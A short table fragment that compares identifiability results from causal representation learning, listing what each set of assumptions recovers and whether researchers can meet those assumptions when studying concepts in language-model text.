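| Polynomial mixing, and data in which each variable is fixed in turn | Each variable, up to order, scale and shift | No. They can hold some concepts roughly constant in texts, but cannot confirm the form of the mixing |
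| Any smooth, reversible mixing, and two perfect interventions on each variable | Each variable, up to order and nonlinear rescaling, and the causal graph | No. Superposition may violate the conditions, and changes to text are rarely perfect interventions |
| Noise of a known form, and many varied soft interventions | The causal graph, and each variable up to mixing with certain causes | They can collect varied texts, but cannot confirm that these vary in all the required ways |
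| Linear features, and pairs of texts in which concepts change in enough different combinations | The concepts that vary, up to order and scale | Partly. They can design the pairs, but may overlook other differences between the texts |
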